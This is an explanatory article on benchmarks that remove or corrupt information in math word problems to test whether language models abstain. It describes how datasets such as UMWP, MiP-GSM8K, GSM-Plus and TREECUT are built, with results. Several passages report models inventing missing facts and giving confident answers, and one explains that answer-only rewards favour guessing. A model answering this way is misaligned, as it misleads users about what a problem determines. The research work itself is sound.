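# Math benchmarks with information removed, and what they test about refusal

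## What makes a math problem unanswerable?

Benchmarks of unanswerable math problems test whether a language model notices that a problem lacks the facts needed to solve it. To make an unanswerable variant, a researcher takes a published problem with one correct answer (the original) and removes or changes something so that the problem no longer has exactly one answer. A premise is a fact or condition in a problem, and a missing premise is one that was removed and is needed to determine the answer. The right response to a variant is to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the problem does not determine one. Many benchmarks pair each original with its variant, because a program that always printed "not enough information" would get every variant right and every original wrong.

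### The original problems

Most variants start from a few well-known collections. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) introduced SVAMP, an easier set of 1,000 problems at fourth-grade level or below, each with one unknown and a solution of at most two operations.

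Harder originals come from competitions that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for American school students. According to MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025), each AMC exam has 25 multiple-choice questions and lasts 75 minutes. Students who excel go on to the AIME, which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from these and similar contests in the MATH dataset, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Researchers often test on smaller sets. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for example, lists 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12, the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.

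Every problem in these collections has one answer because their makers wanted quick, uniform marking. In MATH, the solver puts the final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the answer key after standardizing the notation, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. GSM8K's makers compared different workers' answers and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain a serious error. These errors matter a little here because an original problem that was already broken cannot serve as the answerable half of a pair.

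### The definition, worked through

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Let P be the set of premises and Q the question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from P and resolve Q. Take one premise away and call the smaller set P′. Then P′ and Q form a missing-premise problem if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

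where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. The full premises yield exactly one valid answer, and the premises less one do not.

In one of their GSM8K examples, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week at 60 metres each, so his weekly distance is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. Without the 60 metres, the total is 9d, where d is the unknown length of a sprint. That is 540 if d is 60 and 900 if d is 100, and the remaining text gives no reason to prefer either. Strictly speaking, F(P′, Q) is then empty, because the remaining premises entail no particular distance. If we instead count the distances compatible with the premises, there are infinitely many, so the condition "≠ 1" holds on either reading.

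A gap need not leave the field so open. Fan and colleagues also use a MATH problem about a school of 360 students, in which 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry and 15 take none of them. Calculus has 180 students, and chemistry has twice as many as physics. The overlaps are 75 for calculus and chemistry, 75 for physics and chemistry, and 30 for physics and calculus. How many take physics? Call the number p. Adding the three classes, subtracting the overlaps and adding back the students in all three gives

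180 + p + 2p − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15 = 3p + 15.

This must equal the 345 students who take at least one subject, so p, the number who take physics, is 110. Suppose an editor removes the statement that 15 students take none of the subjects, and let n be that unknown number. Then p = 115 − n/3. Since n can't be negative and the overlaps already put 75 + 30 − 15 = 90 students in physics, p can be any whole number from 90 to 115, which gives 26 possible answers. A solver has to set up most of the equation to see that there is more than one answer, but can tell at a glance that the James problem is unanswerable.

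Deleting a fact makes a math problem unanswerable only if the solution depends on that fact. In one SVAMP problem, Jack starts with 142 pencils and Dorothy with 50, Jack gives Dorothy 31, and the question is how many Jack has now. The answer is 111, even if Dorothy's 50 is deleted. Patel and colleagues added that number on purpose, as irrelevant information that a sound solver should ignore. Deleting the 142 would make the problem unanswerable.

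Some deletions leave a problem answerable because the reader can supply the missing fact. Cobbe and colleagues note that GSM8K problems rely on basic background knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. The set P therefore includes unwritten premises, and the definition does not specify how many of these a reader may assume. Nobody disputes the number of days in a week. Readers could disagree about the length of a typical sprint, though few would take it as given that James's sprints are 100 metres long.

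### Vague, contradictory and unrealistic conditions

A missing premise is one of several defects that can make a math problem unanswerable. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset is called UMWP, defines an unanswerable problem as one with no solution or more than one, whatever the cause. In its example of missing information, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the task is to find their combined total. If Eric has e points, the total is 4e + 8, but the problem doesn't give a value for e.

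Replacing a number with a vague word has the same mathematical effect as removing it. In one problem, Jack gets "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the question is how many more he got later in the day than in the morning. The answer is 13 − m, where m is the unknown number of morning emails. The wording differs, however, because "some" appears where the number should be. A model could learn to use that word as a surface cue without doing any mathematics.

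Some problems are unanswerable because their conditions contradict each other. In one UMWP item, a baker made 13 cakes and sold 91 of them. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so by Fan and colleagues' definition such a problem has far too many answers. Removing a premise from a consistent problem cannot create a contradiction, so an editor has to change or add something. The baker item also breaks off after "How many?", and Sun and colleagues classify it as a problem with no question. An item can therefore have two faults, and a model that points out either one is correct.

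Sun and colleagues also describe problems with unrealistic conditions, such as a negative number of objects or a fraction of something that can't be divided. These are weaker cases of unanswerable problems because the arithmetic may still work. For example, if we accept the −3, a shopkeeper who has −3 apples and buys 5 ends up with 2. Their problems about an unrelated object have a similar weakness. In one, Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells them at 60 cents each, and the solver must find his profit on each apple. Taken literally, the problem has no answer, but it is hard to fault a charitable reader who treats "apple" as a slip and answers 10 cents.

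An unsolved problem differs from one with missing information because its premises fix the answer, even though nobody knows it yet. Fermat's Last Theorem was already true in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Broader tests of whether models recognise the limits of knowledge mix unsolved problems with questions that have no factual answer. The SelfAware dataset, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), contains 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. Their agreement is the best evidence available that these questions are unanswerable, whereas one can prove that the problem about James's sprints does not give enough information to determine an answer.

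A problem can be too hard for whoever attempts it and still have an answer. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of 20 sampled problems. All of the problems had answers. A solver who replies "I cannot solve this" to a hard problem may be honestly reporting their own limits, but abstaining, in the sense used here, means claiming that the problem itself is unanswerable.

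### Abstaining, safety refusals and rewards

Another example from Fan and colleagues shows a good abstention. Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote down the relation between selling price, original price and discount, noted that the discount was unknown, and offered to finish the calculation if the user supplied it.

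Some papers call this behaviour refusal, which can be confused with safety refusal, where a model declines a request because it is harmful. In safety refusal, the model withholds an answer that exists, such as how to make a nerve agent, but there is no answer to withhold when a problem lacks the information needed to find the price of Kyle's book. Models may use phrases such as "I can't" in both cases, but a high rate of one behaviour is not evidence of the other. A model can also abstain on a problem that has an answer, which is called over-refusal. In the extreme form, blanket refusal, it abstains on every problem.

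The way developers train recent models gives some reason to expect that the models will abstain too rarely. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, and developers often train such models by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches a stored key, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Nobody has to read the reasoning, which saves labor but lets errors through. Cobbe and colleagues, who labelled solutions by final answer alone for a different training method, observed that some solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

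Training that rewards correct answers works very well for problems with one known answer. But if the training set contains only such problems, a guess that is right one time in twenty earns 0.05 on average, while saying that the facts are insufficient earns nothing, so the rewards never favour abstaining. It is less clear how much this explains the behaviour of actual models. Fan and colleagues also suspect the reward rules, but as a cause of the very long responses to unanswerable variants. They hypothesize that training rewards format and accuracy but does too little to limit length.

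### Forerunners in classrooms and reading tests

Mathematics educators had studied the same behaviour in children decades earlier. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble gave primary-school pupils problems in which the numbers had nothing to do with the question. In one, 36 sheep are on a boat, 10 fall into the water, and the pupil has to give the captain's age. Many pupils calculated an age. The result has held up in later samples. In *Le problème de l'âge du capitaine*, Vlassis and Demonty (2015) gave 96 pupils in their second and third years of school a version with 26 goats and 10 sheep. 79% answered that the captain was 36, and 21% gave a realistic reply.

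The Grenoble researchers warned against concluding too quickly that the children paid no attention to the text. In one class of 28 pupils, nine said the captain problem was impossible or that they couldn't do it, then answered the next one, which asked the age of a teacher whose classroom has seven rows of four tables. One girl, Anne, asked how anybody could know the captain's age, then multiplied 7 by 4 and made the teacher 28. It may have helped that 28 is a believable age for a teacher. One explanation is that school had never taught these children to think critically about a problem. Another is that school had taught them, accurately, that the problems in a math lesson have solutions and that a blank earns no marks. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) describes a 1980 study by Hughes and Grieve, which suggested that outside arithmetic, too, children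 try to answer nonsensical questions and do not ask what they mean.

Programs that predate the current generation of language models gave comparable results. Patel and colleagues took solvers trained on ordinary word problems and deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best solver still produced the original problem's answer for 64.4% of the problems in one collection and 77.7% in another. These programs could only output an equation, so the experiment could not test whether they would abstain. It does show that the story alone was often enough to produce the answer, since problems with similar wording tended to share an equation.

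Researchers first made abstaining part of a large test in reading comprehension. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a system reads a paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. The original version always contained an answer, so a system could do well by choosing whichever phrase looked most relevant. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer and called the result SQuAD 2.0. To block shortcuts, crowdworkers had to write questions that were relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For instance, one paragraph mentions later conservation laws that met little opposition, and the question is which laws faced significant opposition.

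The best system scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while people scored 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, almost three-quarters of the best system's score. Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared their handwritten questions with questions that a program had made unanswerable by swapping names and numbers or substituting antonyms. The program's unanswerable questions were much easier to spot. After training on each kind, the best system scored 89.6 on the program's questions and 67.6 on the handwritten ones.

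The SQuAD 2.0 team sorted 100 of the handwritten questions by hand to see what made them unanswerable. In 21 the writer had swapped a name, number or date, in 20 the writer had used an antonym, and 7 turned out to be answerable. Sun and colleagues cite these categories as the reference for the five in UMWP, but the two sets match only loosely. Asking about apples in a problem about oranges is similar to swapping a name. However, most of the SQuAD 2.0 categories describe how a question departs from the wording of its paragraph. When a word problem is missing a number, the question still fits the story, and the gap becomes apparent only when someone tries to calculate the answer.

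## How is information removed from grade-school problems?

### Editing by hand

The most direct way to make a word problem unanswerable is to have a person rewrite it. Sun and colleagues built UMWP this way. Two annotators edited problems from existing collections, and an edited problem entered the dataset only if all three volunteers who read it judged it unanswerable. The dataset has 2,600 unanswerable and 2,600 answerable problems. Of the answerable ones, 1,700 come from GSM8K, 500 from SVAMP, and 400 from MultiArith and ASDiv, two more collections of school word problems.

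In one edited problem, Suzanne runs a race for charity, and her parents promise $10 for the first kilometre and double the amount for each kilometre after that. In the original, the race is 5 kilometres long, so they pay 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = $310. The annotator removed the distance, leaving only "a race". The total for n kilometres is 10(2ⁿ − 1) dollars, so a six-kilometre race would raise $630.

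Plain deletions like this one make up only 32% of the unanswerable problems, or roughly 830. In another 49%, about 1,270 problems, the annotators kept the fact but made it vague, with a range, a negation or a word such as "some". In one original problem, Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones, 30 in all. In the edited version, she has "more than 20" white pebbles. If she has 22, the total is 33, and if she has 24, it is 36. The new wording rules out 30, so a model that still gives that answer has ignored "more than".

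The remaining problems have unrealistic conditions (11%), ask about something not in the story (4%) or lack a question (5%). A model's overall score on UMWP therefore depends more on how it handles vague or odd wording than on whether it notices a missing fact.

Some of the edits are subtle and delete very little. In one original problem, a baker makes 167 cakes and 61 pastries, then sells 108 cakes and 44 pastries, which leaves 59 cakes. The annotator replaced the two sales figures with a combined total of 108 cakes and pastries. The baker had only 61 pastries, so at least 47 of the items sold were cakes, and anywhere from 59 to 120 cakes could be left. To see that the problem no longer has a single answer, a solver has to notice that the 108 now includes pastries.

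Other edits are easy to spot. In a problem about three people who share marbles, the annotator changed the final question to be about Johnson, who is not in the story. In another, a machine that produced 30 cans of soda every 30 minutes now produces them every 0 minutes. Hand editing can also leave strange English. In a video-game problem, each player "had not 6 lives", and a model could react to that phrase without working through the arithmetic.

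Hand editing can also produce gaps that take some algebra to find. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models abstain, reprints one such problem from UMWP. A man splits a trip between train and car. The trip takes 6.5 hours if he travels 400 km by train, and 7 hours if he travels only 200 km by train. The task is to find both speeds, but the problem doesn't give the length of the trip. Train and car speeds of 100 km/h and 80 km/h fit a trip of 600 km, while speeds of 200 km/h and 133⅓ km/h fit a trip of 1,000 km. Nothing in the wording looks out of place, but the problem gives only two equations for three unknowns.

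A label can be doubtful even when three volunteers agree on it. In one problem, Molly gets a bike for her thirteenth birthday and rides it 3 miles every day until she turns 16. Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, answered 3 × 365 × 3 = 3,285 miles, which Sun and colleagues list as a hallucination. The only information that appears to be missing is whether the three years include a leap day, which would bring the total to 3,288. Many readers would accept 3,285 as the intended answer.

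Sun and colleagues also tested five volunteers on a sample of 200 problems. The volunteers averaged an F1 score of 93.16%. F1 combines the share of unanswerable problems they caught with the share of problems they called unanswerable that were labelled that way. The volunteers therefore disagreed with the labels on some problems, but the score can't show which were wrong, the volunteers or the labels.

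### Deleting one fact

A person who edits by hand also chooses which fact to remove, and may pick one whose absence is easy to see. To make MiP-GSM8K, Fan and colleagues instead took GSM8K problems with two or three numerical conditions and deleted one condition at random from each. People then checked the results and discarded any problem that was still solvable. This left 582 unanswerable variants, each paired with its original.

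In one problem, the solver must find the original price of a book Kyle bought for $19.50, but the discount has been removed. A 25% discount would make the original price $26, and a 35% discount would make it $30. The phrase "original price" still implies a discount, so a careful reader can tell what kind of fact is missing.

The human check is necessary because a problem can still be solvable after a random number is deleted. Suppose a problem states that a class has 30 pupils, 12 boys and 18 girls. Any one of these numbers follows from the other two, so deleting it removes no information. Fan and colleagues do not report how many people checked the problems, how often they agreed or how many problems they threw out. This makes the labels harder to assess than UMWP's, although a deleted number is easier to check than a vague phrase.

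Limiting problems to two or three conditions probably means that random deletion makes more of them unanswerable. In the problem about James's sprints, the answer is the product of all three numbers, so deleting any of them makes the problem unanswerable. In longer problems, the deletion is more likely to remove a fact that does not affect the answer. The limit also excludes long problems, where a reader would have the most trouble noticing a gap.

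*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. It includes eight variations of each problem, or 10,552 in total. Seven of the variations still have an answer. They change the numbers, for example, or rephrase the text, or add irrelevant sentences. The eighth removes an essential statement, and the right response is to point out that it is missing.

Their example is a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. The variant omits the 16 and begins "Janet's ducks lay eggs per day". If the ducks lay L eggs a day, Janet makes 2(L − 7) dollars, but L is not given. The remaining sentences in Kyle's problem read normally, whereas this opening sentence is visibly missing a number.

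GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the first drafts of all the variations. It sometimes failed to make the requested change, made extra changes or produced an invalid question, so human annotators corrected the drafts after qualifying on a trial set of 24 variations. At least three annotators labelled the same 10% sample, and their labels were consistent 90.02% of the time. The annotators revised 18.85% of the drafts, or about 2,000. This figure covers all eight kinds of variation, so the rate for deletions alone may differ.

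GSM-Plus has a variant for every test problem, so its results do not depend on which problems were easy to edit. However, Li and colleagues had to delete something from every problem, even where any deletion would look unnatural. Fan and colleagues could drop such problems.

### Swapping the question or removing the story

Fan and colleagues made a second set, MiP-SVAMP, by a different method. SVAMP divides each problem into a story and a question. Fan and colleagues shuffled the questions among the stories, checked the combinations by hand and selected 300 unsolvable ones. In one original problem, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones, and eats 9 salty and 14 sweet. The question is how many salty cookies he has left, and the answer is 17. In the variant, the same story is followed by "How many pencils does she have?"

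The new question has none of its original premises, and the remaining numbers belong to a different problem, much like the Grenoble problem about the captain's age. A reader can see the mismatch without doing any arithmetic, and Fan and colleagues describe these problems as easy for a human to identify. Inspecting the problems still matters, because swapping the questions of two stories about cookies could leave both solvable.

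Swapping questions also leaves each variant without a single answerable counterpart, because the story comes from one original and the question from another. Fan and colleagues therefore measured only how often models abstained on this set, so MiP-SVAMP by itself cannot show whether a model refuses every problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues removed even more text to make GSM8K-Abstain, one of the sets in AbstentionBench. They used a regular expression, a rule for matching patterns in text, to find GSM8K problems with context before the final question. They kept each of these problems and added a copy without the context. For example, one problem says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, so the answer is 3 bolts. The copy contains only the question "How many bolts in total does it take?"

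Without the context, even "bolts" could mean rolls of fabric or metal fasteners. One reasoning model interpreted the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. Failures like this differ from guessing the length of James's sprints because the model has to invent a whole subject rather than one missing number.

Kirichenko and colleagues capped every dataset in AbstentionBench at 3,500 items, so GSM8K-Abstain has at most 3,500, including the originals. The procedure is quick because it requires no editor, and they don't describe anyone checking the resulting questions. Checking matters less for word problems than for questions about the real world, because the facts in a word problem are invented and a model can't know them from elsewhere. The team rejected Natural Questions, a dataset of web searches, after finding that many of its queries could be answered without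 any context.

The final question can also contain facts. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied their rule to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one resulting question was how fast the top of a ladder slides down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The question still included the height, but the ladder's length had been removed. If a GSM8K problem gave all its prices and quantities in the last sentence, it would still be answerable after the earlier sentences were removed. Without a human check, such a problem could stay in the set with the wrong label.

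### Rewriting by a language model

Researchers can also have a language model write the flawed problem, instead of deleting or swapping text by fixed rules. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, used GPT-4 to rewrite GSM8K problems and produced 150 pairs of original and flawed problems. They gave GPT-4 an original problem, some examples and one of five rules for spoiling it. The new problem could lack necessary information, describe an impossible situation, contradict itself, misuse a unit of measurement or rest on a mathematical error such as division by zero. For missing information, they told GPT-4 to change only one variable whenever possible.

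A program then discarded drafts that differed too much from the original. It converted sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Drafts had to score above 0.75. The threshold was 0.65 for drafts that described an impossible situation, because they needed more rewriting.

People reviewed the remaining problems, mainly because the flaws GPT-4 introduced were often too obvious. Some drafts contained phrases such as "-3 people" or "x apples". The reviewers changed variables and rephrased sentences so that a reader would have to think about the problem to find the flaw.

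The team later expanded the benchmark to 1,129 pairs, described in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 682 come from GSM8K and the rest from MATH and competitions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the flawed variants and an explanation of each flaw. People kept a variant only if the flaw was real and the wording stayed close to the original. When a flaw was too easy to see, they changed the objects or numbers. Each item includes the type of flaw and the explanation, so graders can check whether a model has found the right flaw.

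In one pair, Zaid earns $6,000 and spends two-thirds of it on rent. He donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with $800. In the variant, he donates three-quarters of the rest. That leaves $500 before the $700 gift, so the calculation ends at −$200. The edit changes one digit and removes no information. The variant is also arguably answerable, because a reader could reasonably conclude that Zaid is $200 short.

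Only a minority of the variants have missing information. Among the 682 from GSM8K, about 100 (14.8%) do. Another 36.8% rest on an incorrect assumption, 24.3% have contradictory conditions, 16.7% misuse units and 7.3% describe an illogical scenario. For the whole benchmark, the paper reports that an average of 8.1% lack information, but this average gives the 19 AIME problems as much weight as the 682 from GSM8K. Counting every problem equally gives about 12%.

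Ma and colleagues attribute the mix to how they generated and filtered the problems. Incorrect assumptions and contradictions produced more plausible questions, so more of them survived human review. In trying to hide the flaws, the reviewers seem to have also removed many of the problems with missing information. This filtering was sensible for a general test of unreasonable problems, but it makes the overall score a poor measure of whether models notice missing premises. *VCSearch* (2024) also tests both missing and contradictory conditions, so any single rate covering both calls for the same caution.

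The similarity check can't show that a variant is unanswerable. Zaid's two problems are worded almost identically, but so are two versions of a problem that differ only in an irrelevant number. Only the human reviewers could tell whether a small change had affected the answer.

A language model that writes the problems may also have an advantage when researchers test it on them. Ma and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1 among the models they tested. Li and colleagues looked for such an advantage in GSM-Plus. GPT-4 correctly answered 87.36% of its own drafts and 85.58% of the questions after human correction, and they concluded that any bias was minimal. This comparison is limited because the annotators left about four-fifths of the drafts unchanged, so the two sets consist mostly of the same questions and both contain GPT-4's writing.

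### What each method controls

Applying all the methods to one problem makes them easier to compare. The answer to the original problem, about Janet, is $18. The version with one deletion comes from GSM-Plus, and the others illustrate how the remaining methods would change the same text.

| Method | What the problem would say | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording, as in UMWP | The ducks lay more than 16 eggs a day, and the rest is unchanged | Janet makes $20, $22 or any larger even number of dollars |
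| One deletion, as in GSM-Plus and MiP-GSM8K | The ducks lay eggs, but the number is missing | Janet makes 2(L − 7) dollars if they lay L eggs |
| Swapped question, as in MiP-SVAMP | The full story, then "How many pencils does she have?" | Nothing about pencils |
| Removed context, as in GSM8K-Abstain | Only the question about Janet's income at the market | Nothing about her income |
| Rewriting, as in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues | The ducks lay 6 eggs a day, and the rest is unchanged | Janet has −1 eggs to sell |

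Deleting one fact needed for the solution most closely matches the definition of a missing premise. The variant keeps the original's story and question, so if a model solves the original and abstains on the variant, the missing fact is a natural explanation. But the model might also abstain because the deletion left a sentence that sounds wrong.

Vague wording and rewriting avoid that problem when done skilfully, because the sentence about the ducks stays complete. They also keep the variant about as long as the original. But both require judging what a reader may assume. A teacher who wrote "more than 16 eggs" might accept "at least $20" as a full answer, whereas the version with the deletion doesn't give a particular income on any reading.

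Removing the context makes it almost indisputable that the income can't be found, and a program can do it consistently. But the original is several sentences long and the variant is only one, so a model could tell them apart by length. The swap keeps a full story, but the question is unrelated to it.

Janet's problem also shows that when a solver notices the gap depends on how the problem was changed. With a swapped question, the solver sees it at the word "pencils". After the deletion, the solver finds it in the first subtraction. In the rewritten version, all the numbers are present, and the solver sees the trouble only after calculating that Janet used more eggs than her ducks laid. A solver who reads "more than 16" as 16 can finish the calculation without noticing a problem.

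These differences are large enough to affect results on problems from the same source. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 95% of the unanswerable problems in GSM8K-Abstain but on only 55.7% of those in MiP-GSM8K, although the two teams judged the responses differently. Neither figure should be taken as the rate at which o1 notices missing information in grade-school math.

The instructions given with a variant also matter. *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024) introduced MathCheck, a checklist that tests mathematical reasoning with four tasks. In one, answerable judging, the model only has to decide whether the problem provides enough information for an answer. The instruction indicates that something may be missing, whereas a model given Janet's problem with no comment has to consider that possibility unprompted.

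Sun and colleagues tested models on the same edited problems from UMWP using three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the problem. The second included an instruction to look for missing or ambiguous information and a sentence to use if the problem was unanswerable. The third included eight worked examples, four of them with unanswerable problems. Only the second and third indicated, directly or by example, that the model could abstain.

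## How can a gap be built in from a problem's equations?

Researchers can write a problem as variables and equations, remove one equation or one known value, and turn the rest into words. If the remaining equations do not determine the quantity the question asks for, the problem is unanswerable by construction. This avoids much of the checking required when researchers edit a problem's text directly, where people have to confirm that the new version has no single answer.

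### A test for linear problems

Many school problems use only linear equations, which multiply unknowns by fixed numbers and add the results. If at least one set of values satisfies all the equations, they determine the asked quantity if and only if some linear combination of them has that quantity on one side and a plain number on the other. A linear combination is formed by multiplying each equation by some number and adding the results.

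Suppose Ann has a pencils, Ben has b pencils, and the problem states only that a + b = 12. Their total is the left side of the equation, so it must be 12. But the equation doesn't determine how many Ann has, since she could have 5 and Ben 7, or they could have 6 each. Multiplying the equation by any number k gives ka + kb = 12k, where a and b have the same coefficient, so no value of k leaves a alone with a coefficient of 1 and b with a coefficient of 0.

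Counting equations and unknowns isn't enough to tell whether a question can be answered. The equation a + b = 12 gives the total, even though it has two unknowns. If the problem also said that 2a + 2b = 24, there would be two equations for two unknowns, but we still couldn't find Ann's number because the second equation repeats the first. If it said that a − b = 2 instead, adding the two equations would give 2a = 14, so Ann would have 7.

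If the asked quantity is a combination of the equations, its value follows by arithmetic. If it isn't, some change to the unknowns will always keep every equation true but alter the asked quantity, as giving Ann one more pencil and Ben one fewer does here. A program can test for this by computing a rank, the number of independent rows in a table of coefficients. If the equations are Ax = d and the question asks for c·x, the answer is determined exactly when adding c as an extra row leaves the rank of A unchanged.

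The test assumes that the unknowns can be any numbers, but the story in a word problem sometimes rules most of them out. For example, Ann buys a pens at $3 each and Ben buys b notepads at $5 each. Both buy at least one, and the bill is $8. The equation 3a + 5b = 8 fails the test, but the only possible answer is that each bought exactly one.

### Cutting a chain of prices

*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) uses a program to generate word problems about food prices from equations. The program gives each item a hidden whole-dollar price between $5 and $15. It then arranges the items in a tree, a network without loops that branches out from a starting point called the root. A link from the root to an item becomes a sentence stating that item's price, and a link between two items becomes a sentence relating their prices.

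In one example, a burger costs $14, and 3 scrambled eggs cost $4 less than 2 burgers, so an egg costs (28 − 4)/3 = $8. A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than 3 eggs, or $11. The path from the root to the sandwich has three links. The problem also includes a pie whose price depends on the burger's, but the pie isn't needed to find the price of the sandwich.

The program makes the problem unanswerable by cutting a link on the path. In this example, it removes the sentence about eggs and burgers. A tree has no loops, so no other route connects the sandwich to a known price. The sandwich now costs 3e − 13 dollars, where e is the unknown price of an egg. That is $11 if an egg costs $8 and $5 if it costs $6. In general, the cut leaves the item the problem asks about in a group with one more unknown price than equations. Changing any price in the group changes all the others, so the item's price can't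 be determined.

This guarantee holds only if prices can include cents. After a cut, the remaining facts could be that 3 pies and 2 eggs cost $25, and 3 eggs and 2 teas cost $25. In whole dollars, the only solution is $5 for each item. With cents, a pie could also cost $3, an egg $8 and a tea 50 cents. Such cases are probably rare, but a model that assumed whole-dollar prices and answered $5 would be marked wrong.

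Ouyang generated 100 problems for each setting and told the models to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient. The table gives the share of unanswerable problems on which a model didn't answer "unknown", which Ouyang counts as hallucination. The last column gives the share of the longest answerable problems that the same model solved.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 6 links | 8 links | Answerable problems solved, 8 links |
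|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 42% | 23% | 18% | 23% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 19% | 45% | 61% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 35% | 63% | 63% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61% | 86% | 89% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 89% | 95% | 93% | 7% |

Each setting has 100 problems, so a rate such as GPT-4o's 61% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Results on the answerable problems help explain some of the failures. With six links, Llama 3.1 8B answered "unknown" on 16% of both the unanswerable and the answerable problems, so its abstentions showed no sign of depending on whether a fact was missing. With eight links, GPT-4o answered "unknown" much more often on the unanswerable problems (39%) than on the answerable ones (2%).

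The reasoning model o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, did worst on the shortest problems. Ouyang checked 20 of its wrong answers on these problems by hand and found the same mistake in all of them. In one problem, a pizza and 3 lasagnas at Taste Good Cuisine cost $48. At another restaurant, a lasagna costs $6 and a pizza works out at $15. The model's solution assumed that dishes with the same name cost the same everywhere, used $15 for the pizza, and got $11 for a lasagna at Taste Good. Under that assumption, the lasagna should have cost $6. The model wrote that the assumption was unstated but common in such puzzles, so it had identified the missing information before filling it in.

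Ouyang also varied the structure of the problems for GPT-4o. The model was more likely to hallucinate when the path was longer, when the problem had extra items off the path, and when items had names such as "a burger at Bistro Nice" instead of "a burger". In two of the wrong solutions with such names, it confused the price of a dish at one restaurant with its price at another. A model could make the same kind of tracking error on a complete problem.

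GPT-4o's hallucination rate also depended on where the cut was. In problems with eight links, it hallucinated more than 60% of the time when the cut was three to six links from the asked item, and more than 70% when it was five links away. The 61% that Ouyang reports as GPT-4o's worst case is therefore the worst only in the first experiment. Cuts close to either end of the path led to rates below 50%. A cut next to the root removes the price that the whole chain starts from, often leaving no stated price in the problem, which is probably easier to notice than a missing link in the middle.

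The program can generate as many new problems as needed, so models can't have memorised them from their training data. But every problem is about food prices, and the wording is unnatural. Few people would describe a menu by saying that 3 burgers cost $6 more than 3 fruit tarts. It is therefore hard to say how well a rate measured on these problems would carry over to questions that people might ask.

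A model could also classify every problem by counting its factual sentences and items. A complete problem has exactly as many sentences as items, because each item has one link leading back towards the root. The cut removes a sentence but no item. The models in these tests evidently did not use this shortcut reliably, but a model trained on such problems might learn to. In the sandwich problem, adding that 2 pies cost $6 more than a burger would make the counts equal again, but the sandwich's price still could not be determined.

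### Turning word problems into equations and back

The wording can be more natural if people wrote the original problems. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) started from the GSM-Plus variation that adds one irrelevant fact to each problem. They recruited 21 annotators from five countries, who first tried to solve each problem. The team discarded any problem that an annotator found too ambiguous to solve or answered differently from the key. The annotators translated the remaining problems into variables, known values, equations and a target variable. A program then checked that the equations produced the right answer.

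This format is called a constraint satisfaction problem, and solving it means finding values for the variables that make all the equations true. In one problem, Scotland has 220 castles, 40% of them are manned, 40% are ruined, and half of the ruined ones are unmanned. The target is the number of unmanned ruined castles, which is 220 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 44. The share of manned castles is irrelevant.

The team created the gap by withholding one value needed for the target, such as the 220. They also withheld the irrelevant value, the share of manned castles, so a model can't succeed just by asking for any number missing from the text.

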